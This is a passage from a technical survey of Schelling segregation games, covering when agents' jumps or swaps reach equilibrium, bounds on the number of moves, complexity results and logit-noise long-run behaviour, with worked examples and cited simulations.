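On maps where the number of neighbours varies more between locations, there may be no potential even with the peak at 1/2. With a peak above 1/2, a ring of six locations with three agents of each type has no swap equilibrium. If the three reds live side by side, the middle red and the middle blue both have a share of 1 and a utility of 0, so they swap. Every other placement has a neighbouring red and blue who each have the other type on both sides, and they swap to raise their shares from 1/3 to 2/3. Agents who want only their own type around them would settle in two blocks of three.

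Jumps may never converge. Suppose a blue agent is between two reds on a ring of five locations, and Λ is at least 1/2. The blue agent's share is 1/3, and it gains by jumping to the far side of one of the reds, where it has one neighbour and a share of 1/2. The other red now has no neighbours, so its share is 1 and its utility 0, and it jumps to the free side of the blue agent. The blue agent is again between two reds. This game has no equilibrium, because a red not next to the blue agent always gains by joining it, and the blue agent leaves once both reds are next to it.

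For peaks of 1/2 and below, Friedrich and colleagues found cycles on regular maps, and one vacancy is enough for a cycle when the peak is at 1/2. The mover still has the same number of neighbours before and after its jump, but it may want more own-type neighbours in one jump and fewer in the next, so counting pairs does not give a potential. A ring with one vacancy and the peak at 1/2 is an exception, because every improving jump there increases the number of agents with a neighbour of the other type. In general, it is NP-hard to decide whether improving jumps can lead from a given placement to an equilibrium.

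### Types on a scale

Income, age and political position vary along a scale rather than dividing people into a few types. *Schelling Games with Continuous Types* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a number between 0 and 1 and defines the distance between two agents as the difference between their numbers. Agents try to lower one of three quantities: the average distance to their neighbours, the largest distance, or the fraction of neighbours whose distance exceeds a cutoff λ.

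On a full, regular map, the average distance and the cutoff cost are both sums of symmetric pair values divided by the number of neighbours per location, so each has an exact potential for swaps. For the average distance, the potential is minus the sum of the distances between neighbours, divided by the number of neighbours per location. Under the cutoff cost, every improving swap increases the number of neighbouring pairs within λ of each other, even if locations' numbers of neighbours differ by one. Neither cost guarantees an equilibrium on every map. When every agent is at 0 or 1, the average distance is one minus the own-type share, so the trees that have no equilibrium in the two-type game have none here either.

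When an agent's cost is its largest distance to any neighbour, improving swaps end on every map. If all agents' costs are listed from highest to lowest, the first entry to change after an improving swap always falls. Suppose agents i and j swap and the cost of a third agent, k, rises. The rise must come from a new neighbour, say i, so k's new cost is the distance between i and k. Agent i's new cost is at least that distance, and it is below i's old cost. Any cost that rises therefore stays below the larger of i's and j's old costs.

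For jumps, the result depends on the cost assigned to an agent with no neighbours. If that cost is 0, the same sorted list shows that agents who mind the largest distance always settle, whatever the number of vacancies. If it is 1, the highest possible, the proof requires fewer vacancies than the smallest number of neighbouring locations that any location has, so that nobody can end up alone. On a ring of five locations with agents of types 0, 1/3 and 1, there are two vacancies and no equilibrium. The agent of type 1 is worst off alone and seeks out the others, but whichever agent it settles beside can jump to a location where its only neighbour is the third agent, at a distance of 1/3. The same ring has no equilibrium when agents mind the average distance.

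In simulations on a 50-by-50 grid with joined edges and 2% of locations vacant, jumps always reached an equilibrium under all three cost functions, even though living alone had a cost of 1 and convergence was not guaranteed.

*Not all Strangers are the Same* (2021) orders a limited number of types and lets agents tolerate a type more the closer it is to their own. Some maps then have no jump equilibrium unless agents fully tolerate the types next to their own. De la Haye and Soheil (2026) report in *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* that, on separate blocks, swaps end when agents mind the largest distance, but jumps can cycle with only two blocks when agents mind the average distance.

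### How many vacancies are too many

| What agents want | Jumps always end with | Jumps can cycle with |
|---|---|---|
| A high share of other types | one vacancy on a regular map or a spider | one on other trees; k on some maps with k neighbours per location, for k ≥ 4 |
| Many types nearby | one vacancy on any map; two if every location has three neighbours | three on a map where every location has three neighbours |
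| A preferred mixture | one vacancy on a ring, with the peak at 1/2 | one on some regular maps, with the peak at 1/2; two on a ring, with the peak at 1/2 or above |
| A small largest distance, with living alone the worst outcome | fewer vacancies than the smallest number of neighbours | two on a ring |

Vacancies matter for a different reason in each row. When agents care about a share, a jump can change the number of neighbours, which is the denominator of the share. Having a single vacancy rules this out only on regular maps. Counting types involves no division, so one vacancy is harmless on every map. When agents prefer a particular mixture, their moves can cycle even if the denominator stays the same. When agents care about the largest distance, vacancies do harm only by leaving an agent with no neighbours.

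### Stubborn agents and valued places

Of these models, only the one by Narayanan and colleagues includes stubborn agents. They prove that a game with a potential function, such as the own-type game at low thresholds, keeps it when some agents become stubborn. The proof does not depend on the agents' preferences, so it also applies to the other potential functions for jumps and swaps.

Games without a potential may have no equilibrium when some agents are stubborn. The tree above has no equilibrium if every agent is stubborn except the two that move among x, y and z. With stubborn agents, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete. The proof reduces from the problem of finding s nodes in a graph H, no two of which are neighbours. There are s + 1 red movers, who can choose between x, y, z and a copy of H in which every location also borders 5s + 1 stubborn blues and 2s stubborn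 reds. If H has s such nodes, there is an equilibrium in which s movers occupy them and the last mover takes x. Each of the s movers then has a share of blue neighbours of (5s + 1)/(7s + 1), just above the 5/7 available at y. If H does not have s such nodes, some mover can always gain by moving. Narayanan and colleagues could not find a game that lacks an equilibrium when every agent is free to move.

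None of these potentials was designed for agents with location preferences, and only the exact ones are certain to remain potentials when such preferences are added. The exact ones are for agents who count neighbours of other types, on any map, and for agents who swap places on a full regular map and care about the average distance or the cutoff cost.

With two types, total utility is no longer a potential function when agents want neighbours of the other type. For example, let block 1 hold a stubborn green agent and block 2 a stubborn red one, each with two free locations, and let block 3 be a single location. A red agent r and a green agent g move between the blocks. Each gets utility 1 if it has a neighbour of the other type. Agent r gets an additional 0.6 in block 2 and 1.3 in block 3, and g gets an additional 0.6 in block 1 and 1.3 in block 3. Agent r starts in block 1 and g in block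 3.

| Jump | Mover's utility before | Mover's utility after |
|---|---|---|
| g from 3 to 1 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| r from 1 to 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| g from 1 to 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| r from 3 to 2 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| g from 2 to 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| r from 2 to 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

In block 1, r already has a green neighbour, so r gains nothing from g's company, while g gains 1 from r's. In block 2, r gains 1 and g gains nothing. Each agent therefore joins the other in the block where it gains from the other's company, and the other then leaves because it loses nothing by doing so. Every jump is a best response, and the two placements outside the cycle, with r in block 1 and g in block 2 or the reverse, are not equilibria either. Without the site values, these agents would settle after at most a few jumps.

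## How many moves it takes and whether their order matters

If every improving move raises a potential by at least δ, the moves end after at most (highest value − lowest value)/δ steps. This bound holds for every starting placement and order of moves.

### From a potential to a number of moves

The simplest case is Schelling's rule with a threshold of 1/2 on separate blocks. With n agents, the potential (the sum of the blocks' majorities) lies between n/2 and n, and every improving jump raises it by exactly 1, so there can be at most n/2 jumps.

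On connected maps the bound depends on the number of edges, m. Echzell and colleagues show this for swaps on a full regular map, where the number of mixed pairs is at most m and falls by at least 2 with every improving swap, so the agents make at most m/2 swaps. For jumps with τ at most 2/Δ, the potential Δ × (same-type pairs) − (mixed pairs) lies between −m and Δm and rises by at least 1 with every jump, so the agents make at most (Δ + 1)m jumps. Echzell and colleagues also describe this bound as proportional to m, which is right as long as Δ stays fixed while the map grows.

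Alimi and colleagues bound the moves of agents who choose among separate blocks by own-type share. With q types, the k residents of a block can form at most q^k patterns in a row, so the block adds at most k log q to the potential Φ. Summed over all blocks, Φ lies between 0 and n log q, however many blocks there are. A move changes Φ by the logarithm of the ratio between two shares. Both shares are fractions of whole numbers no larger than n, so if they differ, the larger is at least 1 + 1/n² times the smaller. Φ therefore changes by at least log(1 + 1/n²), which is at least 1/(n² + 1), and the agents make at most

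n(n² + 1) log q

moves. For 100 agents of two types this is about 693,000. The paper's introduction gives a larger bound that also grows with the number of blocks, but the proof does not need that factor. The number of blocks matters only for the computing time, since a program that simulates the moves has to search the blocks for improvements. The bound also covers the "impact-blind" agents of Gadea Harder and colleagues, whose own bound grows with n⁵.

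### How many moves simulated agents make

Echzell and colleagues simulated both games with two equally large types and τ = 1/4. The maps were square grids with joined edges, from 100 by 100 to 300 by 300 locations, and random graphs of the same sizes. Every location had eight neighbours, and 6% of locations were empty in the jump game. They ran the simulation from 100 random starts on each map. Discontent agents took turns in random order, trying locations at random and taking the first that improved on their own, which need not be a best response.

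The number of moves grew in proportion to the number of edges, and agents settled faster on the random graphs than on the grids. On the largest maps, which have 360,000 edges, the plotted counts reach roughly 2,000 swaps (one per 180 edges) and 5,000 jumps (one per 72). The upper bounds are 180,000 swaps and 3.24 million jumps.

The counts are low mainly because few agents start out discontent. With eight neighbours and τ = 1/4, an agent on a full map is discontent only if it has fewer than two own-type neighbours. In a random placement this has probability 9/256, or 3.5%, so about 3,200 of the 90,000 agents start out discontent. If each swap satisfied two of them, 1,600 swaps would be enough. In the jump game, about 4,200 of the 84,600 agents (5%) start out discontent. The simulations therefore show that moves at a low threshold set off few further moves. They do not test higher thresholds,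 where many more agents start out discontent.

### When places differ by very little

Location preferences can weaken these bounds. One example is swaps on a regular graph where τ is at least 1/2 and each agent has a favourite location. If D is the greatest distance on the graph and M is D + 1, every improving swap raises the potential −M × (mixed pairs) − (sum of agents' distances from their favourite locations) by at least 2. The potential's range is at most (D + 1)m + nD, so the number of swaps is at most half of that. On the 300-by-300 grid, where D is 150, the bound rises from 180,000 swaps to about 34 million.

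With arbitrary site values, the simple bound, which divides the potential's range by the smallest increase a move can produce, can be too large to be useful. For example, if an agent who counts own-type neighbours values one location at 0.6 and another at 0.6000001, a jump from the first to the second may raise the potential by only one ten-millionth.

The number of own-type neighbours is a whole number, so an agent compares two locations by the whole parts of their utilities and uses the fractions only to break ties. Its choices therefore depend only on the order of the fractions, however small the differences between them. On a map with L locations, each agent's fractions can be replaced by multiples of 1/L in the same order, with equal fractions kept equal. This changes no comparison, and every improving move now raises the potential by at least 1/L.

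Large differences can be shortened in the same way. If two consecutive site values on an agent's list are more than Δ apart, no difference in neighbours can outweigh the gap. Reducing the gap by a whole number until it is between Δ and Δ + 1 changes none of the agent's choices. Each agent's site values then span at most (L − 1)(Δ + 1), and the number of moves is at most

L × (m + n(L − 1)(Δ + 1)).

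On a full 8-by-8 board with eight neighbours and open edges, where m is 210, this bound is about 2.3 million swaps, whatever the site values. Site values alone therefore cannot make the number of moves grow exponentially when agents count own-type neighbours.

### Friends who matter by different amounts

Exponentially long sequences can arise when individuals, rather than types, value each other by different amounts. In the housing market of Massand and Simon, with mutual friendships, suppose all friendships are worth 1 and all site values are equal. Each swap then raises the number of neighboring pairs of friends by at least two, so there are at most half as many swaps as friendships. By the rounding argument, the number of swaps stays polynomial with any site values.

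If friendships can have any positive value, finding a swap equilibrium is PLS-complete, even when all site values are equal. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where it is easy to find a starting solution, score any solution and find an improving change if there is one. These problems always have such a solution, but it can be hard to find. An efficient method for any PLS-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class, but nobody knows of such a method.

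Massand and Simon build a housing market from local max-cut, a problem known to be PLS-complete. The task in local max-cut is to divide the nodes of a graph with weighted edges into two sides so that no single node can increase the total weight of the edges between them by switching sides.

1. Each node becomes two agents, a blue twin and a red twin, who value each other so highly that they always end up as neighbours.
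2. The houses form two rows of equal length. Each house neighbours every house in the other row and none in its own, so the twins live in different rows.
3. For each edge of the graph, the two blue agents value each other at the weight of the edge, and so do the two red agents.

When two twins swap houses, their node switches sides of the cut. Both twins gain exactly when the switch increases the total weight of the edges between the two sides, so a swap equilibrium of the market gives a solution to local max-cut.

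The construction also shows that some markets have starting placements from which every sequence of improving swaps is exponentially long, whichever pair swaps at each step. The problem remains PLS-complete if nobody has more than six friends. In Ishizuka's version with exchange costs, it is PLS-hard even if nobody has more than five.

When each agent has at most two friends and site values are equal, Massand and Simon find an equilibrium in polynomial time by replacing the potential with a whole-number one that never exceeds 6n². For some maps, they also give a method that works for any site values and needs no improving swaps. On a star, for example, one can try each agent at the centre, match the others to the leaves as well as possible, and keep the arrangement with the highest potential.

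Such long sequences need some friendships to be worth far more than others. If all friendships are worth whole numbers up to W and site values are equal, the potential cannot exceed W times the number of friendships, so the number of swaps can be exponential only if W is exponential. Two types of agents cannot produce such sequences without site values, however much the types like or dislike each other, because the potential then depends only on the numbers of A–A, B–B and A–B pairs and has at most (m + 1)³ different values.

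A cost of moving also shortens the sequences. If an agent jumps only when its utility rises by more than c, each jump raises an exact potential by more than c, so the number of jumps is less than the potential's range divided by c. On the 8-by-8 board, agents who count own-type neighbours and have site values between 0 and 1 would make fewer than 2,740 jumps at a cost of 0.1. However, they may stop where an agent could still raise its utility by up to 0.1.

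### Who moves next

A potential function guarantees that improving moves reach an equilibrium in any order, but they may take many steps, even if agents choose best responses. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) also builds on max-cut, and describes games in which all players have the same utility but best responses can take exponentially many steps from some starting points.

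Without a potential, the order of moves can determine whether they end. It makes no difference on Echzell and colleagues' map of 16 locations, because exactly one jump is available at each stage of the cycle. It does matter on the ring of nine locations where everyone has the same favourite, because three agents can gain by jumping to the vacancy at each of the cycle's four stages. When location 1 is empty, for example, these are the agents at 3, 4 and 5. The moves end if the agent at 3 or 4 jumps, and the cycle continues only if the agent at 5 jumps.

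If one of the three is chosen uniformly at random each time, each jump is the last with probability 2/3. The agents then make 1.5 jumps on average, and the probability that they are still moving after ten jumps is 1 in 59,049.

In a weakly acyclic game, a random order of moves is certain to reach an equilibrium, but it can take a very long time. Some of Massand and Simon's markets take exponentially many swaps in any order.

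*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) reports earlier simulations by Heinrich and colleagues of games with randomly drawn utilities, in which players moved in random order and chose best responses. With three or more players and many options, the players seemed to reach an equilibrium in essentially all games that had one. Schelling games differ from these random games because neighbours' utilities depend on one another systematically.

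### Everyone at once

All the guarantees so far assume that one agent jumps, or one pair swaps, at a time. If agents move simultaneously, an exact potential is not enough to ensure convergence. Suppose there are four locations, and the only neighbouring pairs are 1 and 2, and 3 and 4. Agents x and y are of the same type, and each gets a utility of 1 if the other is at a neighbouring location and 0 if not. The number of neighbouring same-type pairs is an exact potential.

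| | x | y | Utility each expects from jumping | Same-type pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both jump | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both jump again | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Agent x jumps to 4 to be next to y, while y jumps to 2 to be next to x. Each arrives beside the place the other has just left, and after two rounds they are back where they started. Both jumps are best responses to the placement the agents saw. If only one of them had jumped, the potential would have risen to 1 and both would then have stayed where they were.

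Agents can avoid this by sometimes staying put at random. If each of the two agents stays put with probability 1/2 in every round, exactly one jumps with probability 1/2 in each round, so they meet after two rounds on average. More generally, if every agent stays put with some fixed probability, there is always a chance that only one moves, so in a game with a potential for single moves the agents reach an equilibrium with probability one.

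Cycles of length two are common when players move simultaneously and do not hesitate. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) simulated two players whose random payoffs were correlated to a degree λ. With 50 options each, at least 90% of games ended in such a cycle when λ was 0.9 or higher. With 500 options each, the same was true when λ was 0.75 or higher.

### Eight people in a circle

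People in a laboratory did better than these simultaneous players. Benito, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Schelling Models*, seated students at two Spanish universities in circles of eight, with red and white scarves alternating. Each student earned two euros if at least one adjacent neighbour wore the same colour at the end, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/2. Students moved by inserting themselves between two others. Four groups decided in turn, and eight decided all at once, in rounds.

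All four groups that took turns were content after three moves, and each ended up with one red block and one white block. One student in these groups had no neighbour of the same colour but stayed put and let the others solve the problem. The agents in the model never look ahead like this.

The eight groups that moved simultaneously also all settled, two after one round and six after two. Six or seven groups (the paper gives both numbers) formed one block of each colour, and the rest formed four blocks of two. According to the paper's table of results, 44 of the 64 students moved in the first round, although none of the 64 was content. If all had moved the same number of places, the circle would only have rotated. Because 20 stayed and the others moved different distances, pairs of the same colour formed by chance. The students in these pairs had no reason to move again, and the others could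 safely join them.

In eight further groups, each move cost half a euro. Only 24 of 64 students moved in the first round, and the total number of moves fell from 61 to 33. All eight groups still settled within two rounds, and seven of them ended with one block of each colour.

These groups were very small, everyone could see the whole circle, and one neighbour was enough to make a person content. So the experiment shows that people can avoid the endless chase, but not that residents of a city would. A follow-up, *Strategic behaviour in Schelling dynamics* (Benito-Ostolaza, Branas-Garza and colleagues, 2015), again found full segregation in most cases and extended the theory to include moving costs and people who look ahead.

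## Which equilibria last when agents sometimes err

A game with a potential usually has many equilibria, and agents who make only improving moves stop at the first one they reach. Two agents who both live on the hill, for example, never move to the harbour, although the potential is higher there. Agents who occasionally make a move that lowers their utility eventually leave every equilibrium. If the game has an exact potential and the errors follow the logit rule, there is a formula for how much time they spend in each placement.

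### The logit rule

In each round, chance picks an agent and an empty location, and the agent moves there with probability

1/(1 + exp(−gain/T)).

The positive number T sets the level of noise. At T = 0.5, an agent accepts a gain of 1 with probability 88% and a loss of 1 with probability 12%. As T approaches zero, agents accept every gain and refuse every loss, but an indifferent agent still moves half the time. Following the economist Daniel McFadden, Zhang derives the rule without assuming that agents make mistakes. They always choose what they like better, but their utility has a random part that the model leaves out. For swaps, Zhang uses the same formula with the sum of the two partners' gains, since partners can compensate each other.

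Suppose a single agent chooses between two locations worth 0 and 1, again at T = 0.5. Each time it can move, it leaves the worse location with probability 0.88 and the better one with probability 0.12. In the long run it leaves each equally often, so it spends 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.4 times as long at the better location. This ratio is exp(1/0.5), the exponential of the difference in potential divided by T.

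The same holds for any number of agents. Grauwin and colleagues prove, with an argument they take from Young, that the long-run probability of a placement is proportional to exp(P/T). Let x and y be two placements that differ by one jump. The probability γ that chance picks the right agent and location is the same in both directions, and the mover's gain is P(y) − P(x). If the probabilities are proportional to exp(P/T), the flow from x to y is proportional to

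γ × exp(P(x)/T) × 1/(1 + exp(−(P(y) − P(x))/T)) = γ × exp(P(x)/T) × exp(P(y)/T) / (exp(P(x)/T) + exp(P(y)/T)).

Exchanging x and y leaves the right side unchanged, so the flow back is equally large. This is called detailed balance. Every placement then gains as much probability as it loses, so the distribution is stationary. It is the only stationary distribution, and the probabilities of the placements converge to it from any start, because errors can take the agents from any placement to any other.

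For the hill and the harbour, where the four potentials are 5, 4, 3 and 0, the formula gives these shares of time:

| T | Both at the harbour | Both on the hill | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2% | 24.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |

As T approaches zero, the process spends almost all its time in placements that maximise P. A placement whose share of the time does not vanish in this limit is called stochastically stable, a term Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990.

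### Why an ordinal potential is not enough

The proof requires the mover's gain to equal the change in P. For any loop of moves, the probability of going round in one direction divided by the probability of going round in the other is exp(total gain/T). Detailed balance requires this ratio to be 1, so the gains must sum to zero. At the crossing with two vehicles they sum to 2, so detailed balance fails even though the game has an ordinal potential and every sequence of improving moves ends.

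As T approaches zero, logit behaviour at the crossing does not concentrate on the equilibria. The vehicles spend 50% of the time with both priorities high, 30% with only x high, and 10% in each of the two states that are not equilibria. Indifferent vehicles sometimes lower their priorities by chance, and then both gain by raising them again. Based on the potential of 0, 1, 2 and 0 given earlier for this game, we would have expected both priorities to be high all the time. Lin and colleagues prove that when noise is high, this steady circulation among states is, to a first approximation, proportional to the part of the gains that no common function can represent.

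For agents who care about their share of a separate block, whether the formula holds depends on their utility function. If utility is the logarithm of the share, the potential is exact and the formula holds. If utility is the share itself, the formula fails. For example, if a red agent enters a block with two other reds, a green agent enters, the red agent leaves, and then the green agent leaves, their gains sum to 1 + 1/4 − 3/4 − 1/3 = 1/6, whereas an exact potential would make them sum to zero. With a weighted potential, the formula holds only if each agent's T is proportional to the agent's factor, so that agents who feel more strongly also make larger errors.

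### Potential and total welfare

When utility is linear in the numbers of neighbours and all places are equally good, the potential is half of total utility. Agents who rarely err therefore spend most of their time in placements with the highest possible total utility, however segregated these are. Grauwin and colleagues prove that, when neighbourhoods are separate blocks, the potential is proportional to total utility only if utility is linear.

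Grauwin and colleagues then use Schelling's threshold of 1/2 to show that the potential and welfare can diverge. In their example, two blocks have K reds and K greens each, and a red agent from one swaps places with a green agent from the other. The potential, which is the sum of the majorities, rises by 2. They count all 4K residents as content before the exchange and only the 2K + 2 members of the majorities afterwards, so welfare changes by 2 − 2K. These two results are inconsistent. If an exact potential rises by 2, the two movers must gain 2 between them, so neither can have been content before. In an evenly mixed block, slightly under half of each resident's neighbours are of its own type, so nobody is content at the start under the rule that gives this potential, and the exchange raises welfare from 0 to 2K + 2.

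The loss of 2K − 2 does occur if agents count themselves in the share. An exact potential for swaps then exists as long as the blocks are full. For two blocks of 20 locations, with 20 reds and 20 greens in all, it takes these values:

| First block (second block is the reverse) | Potential | Content residents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 red, 10 green | 4 | 40 |
| 11 red, 9 green | 4 | 22 |
| 12 red, 8 green | 6 | 24 |
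| 15 red, 5 green | 12 | 30 |
| 20 red, 0 green | 22 | 40 |

The first exchange leaves the two movers no worse off, so they make it half the time when they are randomly given the chance, and it makes 18 other residents discontent. The movers gain 2 from each later exchange. Complete segregation has by far the highest potential but the same welfare as the even mixture.

When T is positive, the probability of a pattern depends on how many placements produce it as well as on their potential. The types can be split evenly across these two blocks in about 34 billion ways, but only two placements are completely segregated. Segregation is therefore more likely than an even mixture only if T is below about 0.76.

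### Segregation among people who prefer a mixture

Welfare and potential diverge much further in Zhang's model of an "all-integrationist world". The map has no vacant locations, and every location has k neighbours. An agent's utility rises linearly from 0, when no neighbours are of its own type, to a peak when half are, then falls linearly to M when all are. Because M is positive, agents prefer being in the majority to being in the minority by the same margin.

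Suppose an agent with a own-type neighbours swaps with a distant agent of the other type who has b. They end up with k − b and k − a, so together they gain

[u(k − a) − u(a)] + [u(k − b) − u(b)].

For this utility the first bracket is M × (1 − 2a/k) and the second is M × (1 − 2b/k). The height of the peak cancels, and the potential is −M/k times the number of mixed pairs. In the long run, agents who rarely err minimise the number of mixed pairs, however much they like mixed neighbourhoods. Zhang explains that swaps towards integration are rare because a white agent who leaves an 80% white area for a 60% white one needs a black partner willing to go from 40% black to 20% black, and the partner loses more than the white agent gains.

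In Zhang's simulation, agents had eight neighbours, a maximum utility of 1 and M = 0.6. They started in a chessboard pattern on a 100-by-100 board, where everyone had the maximum utility. If two distant agents of different colours swap, each still has four neighbours of its own type and loses no utility. Their 16 neighbours lose 2.8 in total, and some of them now have a reason to move. After a long run at T = 0.1, the two colours were almost completely separate, and an agent surrounded by its own colour had a utility of 0.6.

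Grauwin and colleagues find the same on separate blocks. With 25 reds and 25 greens in two blocks of 25, and M at 0.5, going from the most even division to complete segregation raises the potential by 6.5 and lowers total utility from 48 to 25. They also work out how a tax could change the long-run outcome. If movers pay a tax equal to the net harm their move does to everyone else, or receive a subsidy equal to the net benefit, total utility becomes the potential. The government would have to know every mover's neighbourhood to do this. A simpler tax charges residents of the local majority θ times the amount by which their own type exceeds half of the places around them. This is equivalent to lowering M by θ/2, so segregation no longer has the highest potential once θ exceeds 2M. In a 2009 working paper, Grauwin and colleagues also simulated votes by an agent's closest neighbours, and found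 that even a little coordination could break up segregation.

### What places do to the long run

Site values add to an exact potential, so each one multiplies the long-run probability of a placement by exp(site value/T). Values that everybody shares make no difference on a full map, because every location is always occupied and their sum never changes. Small differences between the types can matter a lot. Suppose type A lives on one side of a segregated city and type B on the other, and 20 of the locations are on a hill. If each A values a home on the hill 0.05 more than each B does, then at T = 0.1 the placement with As on the hill is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as its mirror image, even though a single agent offered a gain of 0.05 would accept it only 62% of the time.

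Site values can also keep a city mixed. In the two blocks of 20, suppose ten reds and ten greens each value a home in the first block at w more than one in the second, and the others are indifferent. An even mixture houses all 20 in the first block and has a potential of 4 + 20w. Complete segregation puts ten of them in the second block and has a potential of 22 + 10w. The mixture has the higher potential if w is above 1.8, nearly twice the value of being content.

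Even with linear utility, welfare and potential can be highest in different arrangements when locations differ in value, because total utility counts each friendship twice and the potential counts it once. Suppose two friends each gain 1 from living next to the other, and they can choose between two adjacent locations worth 0 and two isolated ones worth 0.75 each. Together they have a total utility of 2 and a potential of 1, while apart they have 1.5 of each. At T = 0.1 they spend 99% of the time apart.

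### How long the long run is

When T is lower, the formula predicts the outcome more sharply, but agents take longer to reach that outcome. To leave the hill for the harbour, y must first accept a loss of 1, and x must then follow before y goes back. This takes 88,000 rounds on average at T = 0.1 and nearly two billion at T = 0.05. In general, the wait grows exponentially with L/T, where L is the loss that agents have to accept on the way.

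Zhang measured how long it took a random city of 10,000 agents to reach a fixed degree of segregation. When T was above 1/2, the simulations never reached it. The waiting time fell steeply as T dropped to 1/4, and hardly changed once T was below 1/40. So agents placed at random can become highly segregated through moves that mostly benefit them. Segregation was also faster with larger neighbourhoods, taking less than half as long with eight neighbours as with four. Agents with few neighbours are often in the same situation, so it takes longer to randomly draw a pair who would both gain from swapping.

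Reaching the long-run distribution itself can take much longer. The mixing time is the number of rounds after which the starting placement hardly matters. For a broad class of rules on a grid, the mixing time is short and the city stays integrated if agents' bias towards their own type is weak enough. If the bias is strong, the city segregates and the mixing time is exponential. The long-run distribution often gives equal weight to a segregated city and its mirror image, and moving from one to the other may take a very long time.

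There is also reason to doubt that agents can always find the maximum of the potential quickly. Bullinger, Suksompong and Voudouris (2021), in *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation*, prove that deciding whether some placement reaches a given total utility is NP-complete when agents care about their own-type share, even on a full map where every location has the same number of neighbours. On such a map the potential is half of total utility, so if logit agents always reached its maximum in a reasonable time, simulating them would solve every problem in NP efficiently.

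### Other orders of moves

The formula assumes that every agent and location is equally likely to be picked. Young's more general method gives each move a resistance, which measures how fast its probability vanishes as T falls. Under the logit rule, an improving move has a resistance of zero, and a move that loses L has a resistance of L. For any placement, one can draw a tree of moves that leads there from every other placement and add up the resistances. The stochastically stable placements are those whose trees have the smallest total resistance.

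With an exact potential P, the equilibria that last are again the placements that maximise P. Take a tree that leads to a placement x, and let y be a placement with a higher potential than x. The tree contains a path from y to x. Reversing this path turns the tree into one that leads to y and lowers its total resistance by P(y) − P(x).

Young showed that on a circle the stochastically stable placements are exactly the segregated ones, and Borchert and colleagues proved the same for three types. In Istrate's model, a grid with opposite edges joined and four neighbours per location, the next pair to consider a swap depends on the last pair that did, as if the idea of moving spread from one agent to another. If, whenever one pair can follow another, the reverse order is also possible, the only stochastically stable placements are still those with the fewest mixed pairs. Istrate points out that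 this fails if the choice of the next pair can depend on the current placement, since even a fairly even-handed choice can then keep the city from ever becoming fully segregated.

### The long run without a potential

Counting errors can show which equilibria last even when no potential is known. *Tipping Points in Schelling Segregation* (2013) considers a ring in which residents of the other type can replace discontent ones, and the two types may have different thresholds above 1/2. Suppose an agent looks at nine locations including its own, and reds want 70% of them to be red while greens want 55% to be green. Three greens who arrive by error in an all-red ring are enough to make a red discontent, but it takes five reds to make a green discontent in an all-green ring. At low noise, the less demanding greens therefore fill the ring almost all the time.

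In *Jamming and pattern formation in models of segregation*, the physicists Rogers and McKane (2012) treat another version of the model as a system that never reaches the balance described above. They derive equations directly for how the population of each district changes, and find that movement jams when there are few vacancies.

Zakine, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2023), in *Socioeconomic agents as active matter in nonequilibrium Sakoda-Schelling models*, study agents of a single type who prefer an intermediate density around their own location. With three agents on five locations, the gains around a loop of four placements do not sum to zero unless utility is linear, so the formula exp(P/T) does not apply. They therefore rely on simulations and on equations for the average density. Agents who prefer a density of 0.5 still gather in areas where it is about 0.58 and leave the rest of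 the map nearly empty, much as they do when the city is divided into separate blocks, where a potential exists. A housing price that rises with density acts like a repulsion between neighbours and prevents the crowding if it is strong enough.

Nonlinear utilities had a similar effect in the simulations by Grauwin and colleagues. Agents segregated despite preferring a mixture, both in separate blocks and in neighbourhoods centred on each agent, where there is no exact potential. They changed from mixed to segregated at an M of about 0.1 in the blocks and about 0.25 in the centred neighbourhoods.

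When two types have conflicting preferences, the agents may not settle into any lasting pattern. Zakine and colleagues simulate a city where both types are drawn to areas with many As, but As avoid Bs. Depending on the settings, the types either end up in separate areas or form clusters that keep moving irregularly across the map, much as A and B chase each other between two pairs of locations.
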